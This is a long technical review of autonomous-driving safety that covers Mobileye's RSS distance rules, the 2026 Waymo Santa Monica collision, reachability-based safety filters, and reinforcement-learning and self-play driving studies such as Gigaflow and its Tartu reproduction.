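RSS treats a situation as dangerous only when the lengthways and sideways distances between two cars are both unsafe. Two cars side by side on a motorway are too close lengthways, but RSS does not count this as dangerous because they have enough room sideways. When both distances are unsafe, the required response depends on which became unsafe last. A car that has closed in from behind must brake, while one that has drifted sideways must stop drifting.

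RSS calculates the safe sideways distance by assuming that both cars accelerate towards each other for the response time and then brake sideways. They must end up at least a small distance μ apart to allow for the slight wobble of normal driving. If one car drifts at 1 m/s towards a neighbour driving straight, with a response time of 0.5 seconds, sideways acceleration of up to 0.2 m/s² and sideways braking of at least 0.8 m/s², the safe distance is about 1.3 m plus μ.

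For oncoming traffic, the safe distance has to leave both cars room to stop, and the car on the wrong side of the road must brake harder than the other. In the delivery-van example, both cars might be travelling at 40 km/h when the self-driving car crosses the centre line. If the self-driving car brakes at 4 m/s² and the oncoming car at 3 m/s², with the same response time and acceleration as before, the safe distance is about 54 m.

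At a junction, a car with priority may drive normally as long as the other vehicle can still stop before entering its path. A car with a green light has priority, but it must still avoid hitting a vehicle stuck in the junction if it has enough distance to brake.

Where a building or a parked van hides part of the road, RSS requires the car to allow for someone hidden there moving at any reasonable speed. Without the limit to reasonable speeds, a car leaving a side street could never rule out a hidden vehicle travelling fast enough to hit it. On a motorway, the vehicle ahead might be hiding a stopped car. Stopping in time from 30 m/s would require a 45 m gap even for a car that brakes at 10 m/s², and drivers often keep less. RSS instead lets the car assume that the vehicle ahead is keeping a safe distance from whatever is in front of it.

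### What RSS guarantees

A car that follows RSS will not cause a collision with another road user if its perception is correct, its response time and braking meet the assumed values, and other road users stay within the assumed limits. If everyone on the road follows the rules, there are no collisions. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) proved the result for movement along the lane with KeYmaera X, a program for checking proofs about moving machines. The proof also applies to code generated from the same model.

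The guarantee depends on the meaning of "cause". In RSS, a road user is responsible for a crash if it failed to make the proper response. If the car in the first example follows at exactly 40.4 m and the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the rear car may hit the front car at about 23 km/h, even though it did everything the rules require. RSS assigns responsibility to the front car for braking too hard, although many people would blame the car behind.

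RSS does not guarantee that a car will avoid every crash. A car hemmed in on a busy motorway cannot escape if a neighbour swerves into it. If the vehicle ahead swerves at the last moment to reveal a stopped car, the follower may be unable to avoid hitting it, and possibly neither of those two cars is responsible under the RSS definitions. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019), which searches simulations for failures, gives an example in which a pedestrian collides with the front corner of a car even though the pedestrian's behaviour towards the car was proper at every step under the selected RSS rules.

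### Objections and Mobileye's replies

Making any RSS limit safer impedes traffic to some extent. If the rear car had to assume that the front car could stop instantly, it would treat every moving vehicle as a stationary obstacle. A developer that wants shorter gaps can assume that its own car brakes harder, which cuts the distance in the example from 40 m to 22 m, but the guarantee then fails whenever the car can't brake at 6 m/s². Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should choose the values, since these determine what a driver may assume about everyone else.

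Slippery roads are particularly difficult because both cars brake less effectively on them. Suppose rain reduces both cars' braking by a quarter, to 3 and 6 m/s², while the software still uses the dry-road values. The required distance rises to about 50 m, but the car is following at 40.4 m. In the worst case, it hits the front car at about 28 km/h. The 2017 paper allows different values for wet roads, ice and snow, but the car must detect the loss of grip before switching to them.

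RSS also depends on perception, because a correct formula gives the wrong distance if the software's estimate of the other car's speed is wrong, and no distance at all if the software misses the car. Mobileye handles this separately, with one perception system based on cameras and another based on radar and lidar (laser sensors). If the two systems fail independently, the chance that both miss the same object is the product of their individual chances. Two systems that each fail about once in 32,000 hours would then fail together about once in a billion hours. The 2017 paper could therefore aim for a billion-hour standard with only about 100,000 hours of recorded data. However, the failures may not be independent, because conditions such as heavy snow can affect several sensors at once.

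A further objection is that cautious cars obstruct traffic. The 40 m gap at 20 m/s lasts two seconds, which leaves room for other drivers to move in, and the self-driving car may have to slow down each time to restore it. *eRSS-RAMP* (2024) surveys modified versions of RSS that aim to reduce overly long distances or cope better with mixed traffic. Mobileye agrees that safer driving is not always better driving. On a residential street lined with parked cars, a vehicle could guard against hitting a child on a fast electric bike only by driving far more slowly than any human does. Mobileye argues that society already accepts some risk there in exchange for mobility, and that regulators should explicitly define how much is acceptable.

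### IEEE 2846

Regulators and developers have a partial answer in IEEE 2846, a 2022 standard from the engineering association IEEE that covers what a safety model should assume about other road users. *Metrics and Assumptions in Safety Assurance* (2020), a presentation about the standard's development, gives the example of how hard to assume the car ahead will brake (b_max in the RSS formula). According to IEEE's *VT/ITS/ADS Behavioral Safety* page, the finished standard sets out a minimum list of reasonably foreseeable behaviours for a range of scenarios.

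The standard is not specific to RSS, and an IEEE white paper (2023) explains how several safety models use such assumptions. IEEE's *Recommended Practice for the Application of Assumptions on Reasonably Foreseeable Behavior* (2024) describes ways to choose numerical values for these assumptions in a given situation, update them as the situation develops and check the results. Two developers could still choose different values and keep different distances. IEEE also warns that following the recommended practice does not guarantee the safety of the whole system.

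### Mobileye's planner in 2025 and 2026

Mobileye still keeps learned driving separate from fixed safety rules. In January 2026, the company told investors that it was training its planner by self-play reinforcement learning, under the name Artificial Community Intelligence (ACI). The company says it uses simulation because planning needs far more data than perception, since each action changes what other road users do next.

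Mobileye's *Prof. Amnon Shashua at CES 2026* (2026) describes how ACI places simulated cars, buses and pedestrians on road layouts from the company's maps. The simulator produces the information that perception would supply, not realistic camera images, and can generate billions of driving hours overnight. Mobileye also inserts rare, dangerous situations far more often than they occur on the road.

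This weakens part of the 2016 argument, which depends on crashes being as rare in training as in real driving. If a simulator produces a hazard a thousand times as often as real driving does, the policy needs about a thousandth as many trips to encounter it. But the simulation has to include the hazard, and the simulated road users have to react realistically.

The vehicle's software works at two speeds. The fast part includes the safety layer. It controls steering and braking dozens of times a second, according to Schwiger (2026) in *Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems*. The slower part uses a model trained on images and language to interpret unusual scenes, such as a police officer blocking a lane and signalling to the car. It can send the planner instructions to drive more cautiously, but it does not steer or produce trajectories. Mobileye's *Driving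 the physical AI evolution* page describes safety layers "with authority over the AI". In September 2026, Mobileye (2026) called RSS foundational to its safety architecture for vehicles.

RSS addresses planning errors, which are only one of the four types of error in Mobileye's safety architecture, according to Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond”*, a report on Shashua's 2025 presentation. AEE Mobility's *New safety architecture for autonomous driving* explains that the architecture also has two overall goals. The car must be statistically no more dangerous than human drivers. It must also avoid unreasonable risks, which meeting the first goal does not ensure, and the developer must disclose which risks it considers unreasonable.

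Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Driving The Long Tail*, give the example of a motorcyclist lying in the road after a fall. If this situation makes up one in a million training examples, a system can fail on all of them with almost no effect on its average error. They propose training against the worst scenario instead:

minimise over models the maximum, over scenarios s, of E[error in s].

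Averaging within each scenario prevents a single mislabelled image from dominating the training. An AI agent called Meteor looks for scenarios in which the system fails repeatedly, then retrieves or generates more examples of them. One failure pattern it suggested is overlooking pedestrians whose legs or heads are out of view. RSS cannot correct this kind of error because it calculates distances only to road users that the perception system detects or that the car must allow for in hidden areas.

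A companion article, *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026), extends the earlier concern about rare crashes to imitation and other learning from recorded data. It analyses a deliberately simplified neural network trained on data in which common situations have several correct answers but each recording shows only one. The resulting noise drowns out what the network learns from rare cases. Learning a case with probability p takes on the order of 1/(dp²) training steps, where d is the number of input dimensions, so a case half as common takes four times as many. The result is for this simplified network, and the researchers only conjecture that deeper ones do worse.

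In May 2026, Mobileye announced on its *AV Safety* page that TÜV SÜD, a German testing company, had certified Mobileye's safety approach for Level 4 driving. Such certification is useful evidence about how a company works, but it does not measure how many crashes the rules prevent.

### Tests with and without the rules

The most direct evidence would come from running the same learned planner with and without RSS. Mobileye's account of ACI gives no crash rates for such a comparison, so outsiders can't tell from it how often the rules intervene or how much of the safety comes from the planner.

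*Driving-Policy Adaptive Safeguard for Autonomous Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020) tested RSS as an emergency brake in simulation, but the driving policy it guarded was a standard car-following formula, not a learned planner. In deliberately difficult traffic, the car with RSS had 8.5 collisions and 92.6 hard-braking interventions per 1,000 km. A safeguard trained by reinforcement learning reduced these to 7.5 and 58.3. After adjustment to ordinary traffic, the collision rates were 8.0 per million km with RSS and 4.8 with the learned safeguard.

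Much of the improvement came from avoiding collisions with vehicles behind. RSS deliberately makes the rear driver responsible for those collisions, because if the front car also had to speed up for a fast-approaching follower, the rules could require it to accelerate and brake at the same time. The learned safeguard could take the follower into account, but it lacked RSS's safety proof.

The nearest evidence for learned planners comes from other distance-based filters. In Li and colleagues' junction simulation, the filter with fixed limits left the car stuck on most drives. Poorly chosen RSS limits could make a learned planner similarly hesitant.

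A policy trained without the rules may produce plans that the run-time check keeps interrupting, which is another source of distribution shift. One study in the *eRSS-RAMP* survey avoided this mismatch by using RSS to block unsafe actions in both training and testing.

*Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026) describes a paired test for a different rule-based guard. The same trained network drives the same simulated routes with and without the guard, which changes each command only as much as its rules require. The routes contain familiar hazards with unfamiliar appearances and arrangements. The main measure is the harmonic mean of the percentage of routes completed cleanly and a driving score that combines progress with penalties for infractions. A car with a driving score of 80 that completes only 20% of its routes cleanly gets 32, compared with an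 ordinary average of 50, so a guard cannot score well by making the car too cautious to finish its routes.

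## Emergency braking and steering: the Santa Monica collision and learned evasion

Mobileye's rules require a car to allow for people hidden behind other vehicles. On 23 January 2026, near a school in Santa Monica, California, a driverless taxi braked hard but still hit a child who had been hidden behind another vehicle.

### What happened in Santa Monica

The taxi belonged to Waymo, which runs driverless taxi services in several US cities. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) bases its preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), on sources that include video from the taxi and a school security camera. At about 8:30 a.m., the taxi dropped off its passenger outside the school, turned left at a stop sign and drove north at 17 mph (7.6 m/s) in daylight on a dry road. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. A 9-year-old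 girl got out of the last one and hurried across the road between that vehicle and the large SUV in front of it. The taxi hit her near its right headlight and stopped almost immediately. She fell, then walked to the kerb, and reported minor injuries.

Waymo is the only source for the impact speed. Its *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) puts the speed at under 6 mph and says that the taxi detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge. Police told reporters that she crossed outside the crosswalk and away from the crossing guard, according to Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026).

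The speed limit at the point of impact was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended about 40 feet (12 m) earlier. At 17 mph, a car covers that distance in 1.6 seconds. The NTSB does not say how fast the taxi was going inside the school zone, or whether it was still accelerating after the turn.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which can order recalls, opened an investigation on 28 January into whether the taxi showed "appropriate caution" so close to a school at drop-off time (*ODI Resume*, 2026). The investigation covers an estimated 3,067 vehicles with the same generation of software. NHTSA also asked how the company maps school zones and detects groups of children, and requested video from the 30 seconds before contact. The public copy of Waymo's reply includes the questions but not the answers.

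The NTSB still listed all aspects of the crash as under investigation in September 2026, and NHTSA does not appear to have closed its inquiry. Neither agency has described how Waymo trained the software that chose the taxi's speed, so the collision is not evidence for or against reinforcement learning.

### Waymo's model of an attentive driver

Waymo also says that a fully attentive human in the same situation would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. An impact at 6 mph carries less than a fifth of the energy of one at 14 mph. If both drivers brake at 7 m/s², the difference in impact speed implies that the human would have started braking about 0.3 seconds later.

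The 14 mph figure comes from a reference driver, a computer model of how a person would respond to a sudden danger. Waymo (2022) introduced a framework for estimating when an attentive driver would react. The company's established model is NIEON ("Non-Impaired driver with Eyes ON the conflict"), but Waymo did not say in its statement about Santa Monica which model it used.

A reference driver needs a starting point for its reaction time, and real traffic rarely provides a clear one. For example, a car that drifts towards the centre line becomes a threat gradually. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) describes timing the reaction from when the evidence begins to contradict what the driver expected. The driver responds once enough surprising evidence has accumulated.

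In June 2026, Waymo (2026) announced a successor called ReD (Reference Driver), which also models how a person brakes and swerves. The research behind it is public. Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025), in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, describe a simulated driver who repeats four steps:

1. **Perceive.** The driver judges distance and speed from how large another vehicle looks and how fast its image grows. Very slow growth goes unnoticed.
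2. **Predict.** The driver imagines several futures for the other vehicle. At first these mostly follow the traffic rules, but if the vehicle breaks a rule, futures in which it keeps doing so become more likely.
3. **Accumulate surprise.** The model scores how badly the current plan fits these futures and adds the score to a running total. The driver makes a completely new plan only when the total reaches a threshold.
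4. **Act.** The driver compares a limited number of plans and picks the one with the best expected outcome. Moving a foot between the pedals takes 0.2 seconds.

Reaction time therefore depends on the situation. In one simulation, two cars were travelling at 15 m/s, 1.5 seconds apart, and the driver behind took 0.6 seconds just to perceive that the front car was braking.

Schumann and colleagues adjusted the model by hand to match how people respond when a car ahead brakes and when an oncoming car cuts across their lane. With the same settings, the model also closely reproduced how people responded to a car pulling out from the right. All three situations involve another vehicle, so they provide only indirect evidence about how a driver would respond to a child running out from behind an SUV.

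### Reaction time and approach speed

Suppose that a car is travelling at speed v when a child appears at distance d. The driver takes ρ seconds to react and then brakes at b. The car covers vρ before it starts to slow down, so the impact speed is

v_impact = √(v² − 2b(d − vρ)).

If the number under the root is negative, the car stops in time. If vρ is greater than d, the car reaches the child before braking begins.

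In an illustrative case, a car travelling at 7.6 m/s brakes at 7 m/s² for a child 5 m ahead. If it reacts in 0.3 seconds, it has 2.7 m left in which to brake and hits the child at 4.4 m/s. If it reacts in 0.6 seconds, it has only 0.4 m left and hits the child at 7.2 m/s. This is not a reconstruction of the Santa Monica crash, because the public accounts don't include the girl's distance from the car when she came into view.

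The table gives the impact speed for three approach speeds, with the same braking and distance.

| Approach speed | Reaction 0.3 s | Reaction 0.6 s | Reaction 1.0 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.6 m/s (17 mph) | 4.4 m/s | 7.2 m/s | 7.6 m/s |
| 6.7 m/s (15 mph) | 1.7 m/s | 5.6 m/s | 6.7 m/s |
| 5.0 m/s (11 mph) | Stops in time | Stops in time | 5.0 m/s |

A driver who takes 0.6 seconds to react but approaches at 5 m/s avoids the child. One who reacts twice as fast but approaches at 7.6 m/s does not. For a given reaction time, the highest speed that still allows the car to stop is

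v_max = √(b²ρ² + 2bd) − bρ,

which is 6.5 m/s for a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and 5.2 m/s for 0.6 seconds.

Slowing down also gives a pedestrian more time to get out of the way. In Santa Monica, the girl came from the taxi's left and the impact was near its right headlight, so she had almost crossed its path. If the taxi had arrived a fraction of a second later, it might have missed her.

### Would a careful driver have slowed down earlier?

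Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, objects that Waymo's comparison begins too late. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, he argues that models like NIEON test how a driver reacts once the child is visible, not whether the driver should already have been more cautious. A child stepping out between vehicles is an ordinary event at school drop-off. A careful person might have slowed down or, as Koopman told Axios (*Robot vs. human*, 2026), taken another route. He points out that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records.

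Waymo's comparison appears to put the human driver at the same place and speed as the taxi. If so, it is useful evidence that the taxi braked sooner than a person would have, but it doesn't establish whether 17 mph was a sensible speed. Koopman acknowledges that outsiders do not know whether the taxi had already adapted to its surroundings. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, told Axios that Waymo should release the video, which would also show what the child was doing before she emerged.

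Whether the taxi did better than a human also depends on which human it is compared with. The speed limit where the taxi hit the girl was 25 mph. In the example above, a driver approaching at that speed with a reaction time of 0.6 seconds would hit the child before starting to brake. The taxi may therefore have done better than someone driving at the limit but worse than a careful driver.

ReD could help settle such questions, because Waymo says it can also model how a competent driver anticipates a risk and avoids the conflict. The company has released the research code for non-commercial use, so outside researchers can check the model's assumptions. To apply the model to the Santa Monica collision, they would also need to know what was visible from the taxi before the girl appeared.

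A learned planner acquires fast reactions more easily than caution. Reacting sooner has no downside on an ordinary trip, but slowing from 7.6 to 5.2 m/s along 50 m of parked cars adds about 3 seconds every time. If the collision penalty is too small to outweigh that delay, the policy will learn to drive past without slowing and rely on emergency braking.

### When braking cannot prevent a crash

At higher speeds, steering around an obstacle can take less room than stopping. If the tyres allow a maximum acceleration a in any direction, the car needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. To move sideways by y, it needs roughly v√(2y/a). Steering therefore takes less distance when

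v > 2√(2ya).

On a road that allows an acceleration of 7 m/s², moving 3 m sideways takes less distance than stopping only above about 13 m/s. The Santa Monica taxi was travelling more slowly than this, so braking was the better choice. On packed snow, with a friction coefficient of about 0.3, the tyres allow only about 2.9 m/s² and the threshold falls to 8.4 m/s. A car travelling at 15 m/s on this surface needs 38 m to stop but only about 21 m to move 3 m sideways.

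The calculation favours steering too much, because a car takes time to turn and must then straighten up before it leaves the road. Braking and steering also share the tyres' grip. A car that uses 80% of its grip to brake has 60% left for steering, and one that brakes as hard as it can has none. A manoeuvre may clear the obstacle and still end in a spin, so an emergency controller has to account for what happens after the swerve.

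### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability finds the states from which a vehicle can still avoid danger. It starts with a safety function h(x), which is negative when state x is safe and positive when it is unsafe. For a car approaching an obstacle, h can be minus the remaining distance.

The value function V(x) looks ahead. It is the highest value that h will reach if the car drives as well as possible while disturbances, such as patches of ice, do as much harm as possible:

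V(x) = min over controls, max over disturbances, of the highest future h.

The car can stay safe even in the worst case when V is zero or less, but it may be unable to when V is positive, even if nothing has gone wrong yet.

In the example with the child, the best control is full braking. The car then needs v²/(2b) to stop, so

V = v²/(2b) − d.

When the child appears, V is 4.1 − 5 = −0.9, and a car that brakes at once stops 0.9 m short of the child. After 0.2 seconds without braking, the child is 3.5 m away and V has risen to +0.6. The car hasn't hit anyone, but it can no longer stop in time. If the road might be slippery enough to limit braking to 5 m/s², V is already +0.8 when the child appears.

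For more complicated manoeuvres, a computer works backwards from the unsafe states. A state is bad if it is unsafe now, or if every available control could lead to a bad state under some disturbance:

V(x) = max{h(x), min over controls, max over disturbances, of V(x′)},

where x′ is the next state. The computer repeats this calculation until V stops changing or covers the required number of seconds. The states with positive V form the backward reachable tube, and the remaining states are the safe set.

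Engineers can use V at run time or in training. A run-time filter lets the learned policy drive while V is clearly negative and, when V nears zero, overrides the policy with the control that keeps V lowest. In training, a positive V can count as a safety cost. This gives the policy a training signal before a collision happens, which helps because there are few crashes to learn from.

Calculating V exactly is rarely practical for a realistic car. A grid with six state variables and 100 values for each has a trillion cells. Researchers therefore train neural networks to approximate V, but the approximation loses the mathematical guarantee.

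### A learned safe set on a slippery road

In *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance*, Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to steer around a stationary obstacle on a road with a friction coefficient of 0.3. Their safety function combines overlap with the obstacle and loss of stability in a slide, and is positive when either is serious enough.

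The data for learning V came from five professional drivers, who carried out more than 300 avoidance manoeuvres in an ordinary passenger car, a Changan Deepal SL03. The researchers mirrored and shifted the recordings to produce about 4.4 million samples. About 35% of the trajectories ended in a collision. The network learned V from these samples, with extra weight on the safer actions that drivers had taken in similar states.

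The researchers then trained the steering policy in simulation with soft actor-critic and a Lagrange multiplier. The safety cost was zero inside the learned safe set and rose to one outside it. The multiplier responded to the current violation, the accumulated violation and the trend in violations, which makes it less likely to overshoot than the standard version. They compared the full method with one that used only the present value of h and one that kept V but used the standard multiplier. The results are averages over ten random seeds.

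| Method | No collision | Passed obstacle and recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Learned V, improved multiplier | 100% | 100% |
| Present h only, improved multiplier | 100% | 70% |
| Learned V, standard multiplier | 100% | 90% |

All three methods avoided the obstacle every time, so looking ahead made no difference to the collision rate in this test. It did help the car return to its lane without leaving the road or turning too far. But the sample is small. If each seed represents one run, even ten runs without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of about 25%.

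The policy also drove the real car on a slippery test track at about 15 m/s, with electronic stability control switched off. The baseline was a conventional system that planned a collision-free path and followed it using model predictive control, which repeatedly optimises the next few moments of driving. Both avoided the obstacle. With the learned policy, the car's peak sideways speed was 0.67 m/s rather than 1.24 m/s, and its peak rate of rotation was 16 degrees per second rather than 32. The learned policy also needed less than half as much steering. Jiang and colleagues present only one comparison on the real car and no success rate, so the test shows that the policy can work on a real vehicle but not how reliably.

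The policy's biggest limitation is that it trained at one friction level and receives no measurement of grip, only the car's motion and the obstacle's position. If the friction coefficient falls from 0.3 to 0.2, moving 3 m sideways at 15 m/s takes about 26 m of road instead of 21 m. A policy trained with more grip may start too late or steer too hard. The researchers plan to add changing road surfaces, imperfect sensing and moving obstacles.

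The method is also less conservative about disturbances than the theory. The equation for V assumes the worst possible disturbance, but the training formula uses the next state in the recording. The network therefore learns only from disturbances that happened during the test drives, and its training does not account for a patch of ice that no driver hit.

### Learning evasion from racing

In *Autonomous Vehicle Collision Avoidance With Racing Parameterized Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sivashangaran, Dutta and colleagues (2026) trained policies to overtake 15 other cars on a simulated racetrack, then tested them at a model road junction. They reasoned that fast racing and emergency evasion both require a car to manoeuvre at the limit of its tyres' grip.

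The reward has no collision penalty. At each step, the policy earns 5T², where T is the throttle setting from 0 to 1, and it loses 2 points for swinging the steering from one extreme to the other in a single step. A collision ends the run, so the policy loses the points it would have earned later. At full throttle with a discount factor of 0.99, those future rewards are worth up to 5/(1 − 0.99) = 500 points. The researchers chose this design because an explicit penalty can make a policy too cautious. However, the design also makes the number of points lost in a crash depend entirely on how fast the car could have continued.

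The researchers trained one policy to drive with the traffic and another to drive against it, then transferred both to a one-tenth-scale car without further training. A second model car approached from the right, straight ahead or the left, and each controller had ten trials per direction at 1 m/s. The baseline combined MPC with a virtual force that pushes the car away from obstacles.

| Controller | From the right | Head-on | From the left |
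|---|---|---|---|
| MPC baseline | 70% | 10% | 60% |
| Racing with the traffic | 80% | 30% | 70% |
| Racing against the traffic | 80% | 60% | 70% |

The advantage in the side collisions is one trial out of ten and could easily be chance. The head-on result, six successes against one, is more convincing and suggests that practice against oncoming cars helped. Even so, the best policy crashed in four of the ten head-on trials.

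Sivashangaran and colleagues attribute the baseline's poor head-on result to slow computation, since it took 13.2 milliseconds to choose an action and the neural network took 0.2. That explanation seems incomplete, because if the cars approached each other at 2 m/s, they moved less than 3 cm closer during the baseline's calculation. The baseline also used a simplified model of the car and planned only ten steps ahead, which may have mattered more.

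The hardware test probably did not reach the limit of tyre grip either. At 1 m/s, even a turn with a radius of half a metre requires a sideways acceleration of only 2 m/s², well below what rubber tyres can usually provide on a dry floor. The results therefore provide little evidence of whether the policy could control a full-size car in a skid.

The policy's sensing is another weakness. It receives 170 distance measurements across a 90-degree view ahead but no earlier measurements, so it has no direct information about whether an obstacle is approaching or standing still. A car coming from the side may also enter its view late. Jiang and colleagues avoid the sensing problem by giving their policy the obstacle's exact position, which a real perception system would have to estimate in time.

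Either policy could fail around other road users. A stationary obstacle never reacts, but an oncoming driver may see the danger and swerve to the same side. The policy may also steer the car toward a cyclist. Neither experiment included a third road user, so a successful swerve meant only that the car missed the first obstacle.

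## Learning to drive by self-play: Gigaflow and the Tartu reproduction

Practising against a single obstacle teaches a policy little about how other drivers will respond. In self-play, many copies of the policy drive among one another in simulation. The traffic improves along with the policy, and nobody has to script the other vehicles or record human drivers. Self-play has produced programs that play Go and chess better than any human. Researchers at Apple applied self-play to driving on a far larger scale than earlier experiments (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025, *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*).

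### Gigaflow's simulated traffic

The Gigaflow simulator produces no camera images. Each vehicle receives numbers that describe its own motion, the nearby lanes and road edges, the traffic lights, and the position, size and velocity of up to 20 road users within 200 metres, but not their destinations. Every 0.3 seconds, the policy picks one of 12 combinations of changes in forward and sideways acceleration.

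Eight graphics processors run 38,400 of these worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users. In an hour they simulate 7.2 million km, which would take one car 42 years of non-stop driving. The simulation costs less than $5 per million km. The full training run covered 1.6 billion km in under ten days.

For the roads, the researchers stretched, skewed and mirrored eight synthetic maps made for the CARLA simulator, producing 128 variants. Road users start in random places and drive to random destinations. Training uses no recordings of human driving and no hand-designed scenarios.

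### A different driver in every vehicle

One neural network controls every car, truck, cyclist and pedestrian. To make them behave differently, the simulator gives each one its own random characteristics and reward function, and supplies these to the policy as extra inputs. Reaching a waypoint or destination always earns 1 point. Other values vary:

| Characteristic | Range |
|---|---|
| Length | 0.8 to 7 m |
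| Width | 0.8 to 3 m |
| Penalty for a collision | 0 to 3 points, plus 0.1 for each m/s of speed |
| Penalty for leaving the road | 0 to 3 points |
| Penalty for crossing a stop line on red | 0 to 1 point |
| Preferred position in the lane | Up to 0.5 m either side of the centre |

Some of the resulting drivers are cautious, others run red lights, and a few drive against traffic. A vehicle has no information about the others' settings, so the policy has to learn to handle all these driving styles.

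Even at the most cautious setting, the penalty for a crash at 10 m/s is only 4 points, equal to the reward for reaching four waypoints. By the indifference test, this penalty allows a great deal of risk, although the trained policy may drive much better than the test requires.

The simulator also makes some drivers unreliable. Up to 5% occasionally fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10% sometimes brake sharply for no reason. The training algorithm discards these vehicles' experience, so the policy learns to drive among bad drivers without being trained on their mistakes.

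Traffic lights change at random, and in a fifth of episodes none of them work. Red lights last at most 10 seconds. If waits in training were much longer, running the light might give a policy a better return, because discounting makes earlier rewards worth more.

### Learning from unusual moments

Gigaflow uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. A second network, called the critic, estimates the expected return V(s) from each state. The algorithm then calculates each action's advantage, which measures how much better things went than the critic expected. In its simplest form, this is

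A = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

where r is the reward and s′ is the next state. PPO makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. It maximises the average of

min[ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A],

where ρ is the action's new probability divided by its old one. The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and Gigaflow sets ε to 0.2. If an action with a probability of 10% turns out well, the objective gives no further credit for raising its probability above 12% in that update. This stops a lucky outcome from changing the policy abruptly.

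For most of the 1.6 billion km, a vehicle is following its lane, so the critic predicts the return accurately, the advantage is close to zero, and the policy has almost nothing to learn. Gigaflow therefore discards every sample whose advantage is smaller than 1% of the recent maximum, which removes about 80% of the samples. The filter made training 2.3 times as fast. It also produced a better driver in a shorter test run, where the policy trained without the filter failed to reach up to 5% of its destinations in time.

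### Benchmark results without human data

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested one trained policy on three public benchmarks without further training. They compared it with the best earlier methods, which other researchers had designed or trained for each benchmark. All scores are out of 100.

| Benchmark | Other traffic | Gigaflow | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, average of three route sets | Rule-based vehicles and sudden hazards | 94.7 | 88.3 |
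| nuPlan | Car-following model on real maps | 93.8 | 92.2 |
| Waymax | Car-following model on recorded paths | 99.2 | 94.3 |

The policy trained on variants of CARLA's maps, so the CARLA roads were not entirely new to it. The nuPlan and Waymax results are stronger evidence that it can handle unfamiliar roads, because both benchmarks use real streets that were not in its training. Waymax has no official overall score, so the researchers defined one.

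In Waymax, the policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 short scenarios. The researchers reviewed every collision and judged that five were both avoidable and the policy's fault. In most of the others, a simulated vehicle drove into the policy's car or the scenario began with two road users already overlapping.

### What the 3 million km figure counts

In a separate test, the policy drove an average of more than 3 million km, or 17.5 years of continuous driving, between incidents. Any collision or departure from the road counted as an incident. The researchers compare this with a human rate of one crash per 829,000 km in the United States, which uses a less strict definition because it includes only crashes reported to the police.

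The test was also much easier than real driving. It took place in Gigaflow's own simulator, where the same policy controlled all 50 vehicles in each world, with the penalties for collisions, leaving the road and running red lights set to their maximum. The researchers removed the random disturbances to vehicle movement and restored CARLA's regular traffic lights. They also made each vehicle register as 10 cm larger on every side and let the policy make 15 decisions a second instead of about three. The result therefore measures how well cautious copies of one policy avoid one another.

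The figure for Waymax is very different. Each scenario covers less than 100 m, so all 44,097 add up to at most about 4,400 km. Five avoidable collisions over that distance amount to at least one per 880 km. The difference shows how much the distance between incidents depends on the surrounding traffic. The Waymax figure is not an estimate of the crash rate on real roads, because perception errors and erratic simulated drivers contributed to some of the collisions.

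### The Tartu reproduction

In August 2026, Sisask et al. published an attempt to build a similar system at the University of Tartu in Estonia, where they hope to eventually use it in a real car. They trained it with PufferDrive, an open-source driving simulator and training program, on a detailed map of Tartu with 436 km of drivable lanes.

The Tartu team trained two small models, each with about 600,000 parameters (adjustable numbers), a tenth as many as Gigaflow. One, called Deep Sets, summarises all nearby objects of the same type in a single list of numbers. The other is a Transformer, which can relate each object to every other. In eight to ten days on one graphics processor, Deep Sets gained 630 years of driving experience and the slower Transformer gained 57 years. Gigaflow had 9,500 years of experience.

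The researchers also varied the physics. Each simulated vehicle had its own tyre grip, and its steering and acceleration could be up to 10% stronger or weaker than the policy requested. The policy had no direct information about these differences. This technique, called domain randomisation, is meant to make a policy robust enough to work in a new simulator or a real vehicle. Models trained without the variation in steering and acceleration made no meaningful progress in CARLA, where cars respond differently to the controls.

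Both models scored far below Gigaflow on the CARLA Leaderboard test routes. The driving score is the share of each route completed, multiplied by a factor that falls with every infraction and averaged over all routes.

| Model | Driving score | Route completed | Infraction factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Sets | 30 | 56% | 0.60 |
| Transformer | 29 | 84% | 0.41 |
| Gigaflow | 93 | 97% | 0.95 |

The Transformer completed much more of its routes than Deep Sets, but it broke more traffic rules, which cancelled out the advantage. Collisions explain little of the gap. Across three sets of CARLA routes, the Transformer had 15 collisions with vehicles and one with a pedestrian, broadly similar to Gigaflow's record.

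### Red lights, stop signs and crosswalks

Sisask et al. inspected 110 of the Transformer's red-light violations. About 84% occurred because CARLA and the training simulator define a violation differently. In these cases, the car had crossed the stop line before the light turned red. The training simulator allowed this, but CARLA requires the car to be fully inside the junction by then.

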